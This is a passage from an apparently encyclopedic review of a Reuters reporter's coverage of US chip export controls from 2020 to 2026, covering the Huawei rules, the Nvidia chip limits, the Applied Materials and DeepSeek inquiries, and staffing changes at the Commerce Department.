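BIS adopted a version of the change on 15 May 2020, with immediate effect. As in the February draft, using American equipment in a foreign factory could now bring a chip under US control, and Hughes Hubbard (2020), another law firm, stressed that the amount of American content no longer mattered. But the rule was narrower than the draft because it covered only chips that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other foreign companies until BIS closed most of that gap in August 2020. The February report was therefore accurate about the method, but BIS took two steps and six months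 to impose the broad cut-off it described.

The rule also included details that were not in the report. BIS would refuse licences for the chips by default, which made the requirement close to a ban. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production, according to Silicon UK's *US Tightens Export Controls In Move Aimed At Huawei*. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and said in July that it did not plan to supply the company after the mid-September deadline.

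Later events partly supported both sides of the February argument. Huawei moved further into chipmaking, and Sisak and Neumeister describe it as an important alternative to Nvidia in China, which is roughly what the opponents had feared. But in September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company could not make enough AI chips and servers to meet demand in mainland China.

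## Reporting on chip controls and the Commerce Department since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted whole classes of goods for every buyer in China, whereas the 2020 rule on chips made abroad had targeted only Huawei. The new controls covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Suppliers also needed a licence to ship even ordinary American goods to a Chinese factory for use in making any of three types of advanced chip.

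Reporters covering the new controls had to find out the technical threshold, whereas the key fact about an Entity List decision is the name of a company. A chip designer could keep selling to China by staying just under the threshold. BIS would then move it, so one rule tended to lead to another.

Freifeld reported the plan almost a month before the rule came out. In a story that The Japan Times ran on 12 September 2022, she expected BIS to require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how advanced the production process is. The eventual rule was a little broader, starting at 16 or 14 nanometres for processors and other logic chips and also covering two kinds of memory chip. By 13 October, in a story on the Australian technology site iTnews, she was reporting with Jane Lanhee Lee and Alexandra Alper on American efforts to stop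 the controls from disrupting supply chains.

Freifeld also continued to cover the courts. In September 2022 she reported on a judge's questions about the documents the FBI had seized from Trump's Florida home, and in January 2023 on the five-month sentence for Allen Weisselberg, the former finance chief of Trump's company.

### Forthcoming rules: the October 2023 reports

The 2022 controls required a licence to export a data centre chip to China only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia legally designed its chips for China to stay within the bandwidth limit. One of them, the H800, matched the computing power of the banned H100 at some settings used in AI work. Chinese companies could also buy the banned chips through subsidiaries abroad.

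Freifeld reported on plans to close both gaps within a few days. *Biden eyes adding AI chip curbs to Chinese companies abroad* (Alper and Freifeld, 2023) cited four people who said the administration was considering how to stop sales to the overseas subsidiaries. One person said the measure could be part of rules due within days. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

The second report, Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China*, appeared by 16 October under Freifeld's byline. Nearly all its details came from one anonymous US official. Other people told her to expect the rules that week, and she warned readers that such timetables often slip. The Commerce Department again declined to comment.

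BIS issued the rules on 17 October. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) makes it possible to check her account in detail:

| What Freifeld's sources told her | What BIS announced |
|---|---|
| BIS would stop using bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict | The same |
| A new "performance density" limit would prevent workarounds | The same, alongside the existing performance limit |
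| Companies would report sales of chips just below the limits, and could ship unless told otherwise | Companies must notify BIS, and the government decides within 25 days whether to require a licence |
| Consumer chips would be exempt, but companies would report orders for the most powerful ones | The same, with notification for a small number of gaming chips |
| The rules might cover Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries | A worldwide licence requirement for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China |
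| The rules would not restrict cloud computing, but BIS would ask for comments on the risks | The same |

The official declined to say which chips the rules would restrict. Freifeld reported that other sources thought the administration wanted to block the H800, and the new limits did cover it.

Her report did not mention that, in the same package, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List and gave foundries new checks to make on their customers' designs.

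One unnamed source is normally weak support for a story with this much technical detail, but this source evidently knew the final text. The timing suggests a planned briefing, although nothing in the report confirms it. A briefing on a final text would be easier to report accurately than the subject of the February 2020 report on Huawei, a draft that officials were still arguing over.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcing the measure on overseas subsidiaries might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence wherever the Chinese-owned buyer was located. Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

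### Investigations: Applied Materials and DeepSeek

Applied Materials, based in California, is the largest American maker of chipmaking equipment. On 16 November 2023, Freifeld (2023) reported in *Exclusive-Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* that the Justice Department was investigating the company over sales to SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. According to three people familiar with the investigation, Applied then shipped equipment from its plant in Massachusetts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which sent it on to SMIC without export licences. Two of them said the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022. One said the equipment was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

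Nobody quoted in the report denied it. Applied said it had disclosed a subpoena from the Massachusetts prosecutors in October 2022 and was cooperating, and the prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The company had described the subpoena only as a request for information on certain shipments to customers in China. Freifeld added the customer, the route and the criminal investigation, but wrote that Reuters could not determine whether Applied had broken the law. According to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas from US government agencies over shipments*, BIS sent a subpoena in the same month as Freifeld's report, and the prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed in February 2024.

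The case ended on 11 February 2026 with a civil settlement. Applied agreed to pay BIS $252 million for 56 illegal shipments (Freifeld and Ward, 2026, *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*). The goods were ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS confirmed the route through South Korea, the missing licences and the dates.

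In the official documents, BIS valued the illegal shipments at about $126 million, well below the "hundreds of millions" in the 2023 report. The source may have exaggerated, or prosecutors may at first have been examining more shipments than BIS eventually penalised. Freifeld and Ward mentioned the 2023 exclusive in their story and gave the $126 million figure, but left out the higher estimate.

Applied Materials (2026) announced that the Justice Department and the SEC had also closed their inquiries, including the criminal investigation, without action, and blamed the shipments on a "misunderstanding" of the rules. This outcome is consistent with Freifeld's 2023 report, which had said that charges might not follow, though anyone who remembered only the words "criminal probe" would have expected them. BIS still imposed the largest fine the law allowed, and said the executives responsible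 no longer worked for the company.

BIS called the fine the second-highest in its history, which suggests that by February 2026 it had not fined TSMC the $1 billion or more that Freifeld's sources had thought possible ten months earlier.

The outcome of the DeepSeek inquiry is less clear. In January 2025 the Chinese company released a free AI assistant that it said used less data and cost far less than American models, and US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. Freifeld (2025) reported in *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department was looking into whether the company had used chips that the US does not allow into China.

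The department has not announced a finding. Later evidence came from other unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised a December report that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed them, waited for inspections to pass, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Even if accurate, the report concerns an upcoming model, so it does not answer the department's question from the start of the year.

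*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of officials from several US departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. As of June 2026, the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Published rules and their present status

Most of the rules Freifeld covered in 2025 did not last in their original form, so her stories from that year are a poor guide to the law as of December 2026.

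In January 2025 she covered the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's tiered system of AI chip controls. Under its exemption for small orders, most foreign buyers could get up to the computing power of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. That was enough for a university but far too little for a company training the most advanced models. BIS set the limit as a combined score of 26.9 million, rating each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits each operation handles. An H100 scores about 15,800.

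Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS confirmed the repeal that Freifeld had reported and told its staff not to enforce the rule. The announcement, as it appears in BIS's *News and Updates*, promised a replacement. It also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", a term that Trump only later ordered the government to use in place of "AI", so BIS has evidently edited the text since.

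In her April 2025 story on the possible changes, she noted that ending the tiers could make chips a stronger bargaining tool in trade talks. Something similar happened with the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, when BIS allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without licences, under an agreement that included Emirati investment in American data centres.

On 29 May 2025 The Japan Times carried Freifeld's report that the US had ordered companies to stop shipping a range of goods, including chip design software and chemicals for chipmaking, to China without a licence. The government sent the order to companies in private letters. The curbs on design software lasted about five weeks. In early July the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, announced that the government had lifted the curbs.

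Sales to companies on the Entity List remained illegal without a licence. Later that month Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million, mostly for selling $45 million of design tools and technology to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name.

Controls on Nvidia's chips loosened over the same period. In July 2025 Freifeld reported that the company planned to resume the sales to China that Washington had restricted in April, and in August that Trump was open to allowing a weaker version of Blackwell. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications to sell China the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, and similar chips case by case. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

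At the end of August 2025 BIS withdrew the waivers that let Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's former plant in the Chinese city of Dalian receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licences. The Dalian plant was listed under Intel's name, although Intel had already sold it to SK Hynix. BIS gave the companies 120 days to apply for licences and said it would approve what they needed to keep existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. BIS has not restored the waivers, but Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly obtained one-year licences for 2026.

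A month later Freifeld covered the subsidiaries rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule. Until then the Entity List had applied only to the companies it named, so BIS had listed Huawei's affiliates one by one. The new rule automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed companies. A large minority stake required exporters to investigate further but did not trigger the restrictions.

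The 2025 rule covers everything the Entity List restricts, but only for companies that listed firms own. It is separate from the October 2023 measure on overseas subsidiaries, which covers advanced chips and applies to any company with a Chinese parent, whether or not the parent is on a list.

The 2025 rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce too. The rule will return on that date unless BIS extends the suspension again.

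The latest rule on her beat took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with a question the October 2023 rules left open. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can still rent time on one in another country. Alper and Freifeld had quoted Timothy Fist, a think tank researcher, as saying this was completely legal.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

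Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Malaysia and four others. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. BIS is taking public comments until January, so the details may change.

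Alongside these broad rules, the Commerce Department still uses its older method of naming individual companies. Four days after the November rule took effect, it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of a scandal involving Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). Megaspeed now needs a US licence to obtain advanced chips.

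### Inside the Commerce Department

Freifeld also reports on the officials who write and enforce the rules. On 23 January 2026, Freifeld and Shepardson (2026) reported the departure of Elizabeth Cannon in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say*. Cannon ran the BIS office that investigates foreign threats to American technology supply chains and controls imports rather than exports. The office had barred nearly all Chinese passenger cars from the US market over fears about the data they collect, and banned the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software.

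"Pushes out" is a stronger claim than "resigned", and it relies on unnamed sources. Two of them said the department would have reassigned Cannon if she had stayed, and that it planned to give her post to a political appointee. BIS did not dispute this, and its spokesperson said that "recent staffing changes" would strengthen the office.

The Commerce Department had withdrawn a proposal to restrict Chinese drones two weeks earlier, and had not issued a rule on Chinese trucks that it had been considering since September. Freifeld and Shepardson wrote that the trade truce had put import and export actions against China on hold. They also listed three other experienced officials who had left BIS within a year. One was Matthew Borman, who had helped shape export controls for decades before the administration pushed him out too.

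As a Justice Department prosecutor, Cannon had worked on the 2017 case against ZTE, which Freifeld covered. Some of the people in Freifeld's export controls coverage have been involved in the field for years, though that history doesn't make Cannon a source for the story.

Two later developments suggest that the turmoil went beyond one office. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, the agency said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual admission from the agency responsible for export controls. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations, and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. Like the report on Cannon, the CBS report relies on insiders' accounts. Lutnick is due to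 testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

Some of Freifeld's 2026 work is not about export controls. She reported that the US had added 43 Chinese companies to its forced labour list, for a total of 187. American law presumes that these companies use forced labour and bars their goods unless the importer can prove otherwise. This list is also called an Entity List, but it restricts imports and BIS does not run it. Her May report from the protests in Newark was unrelated to trade.
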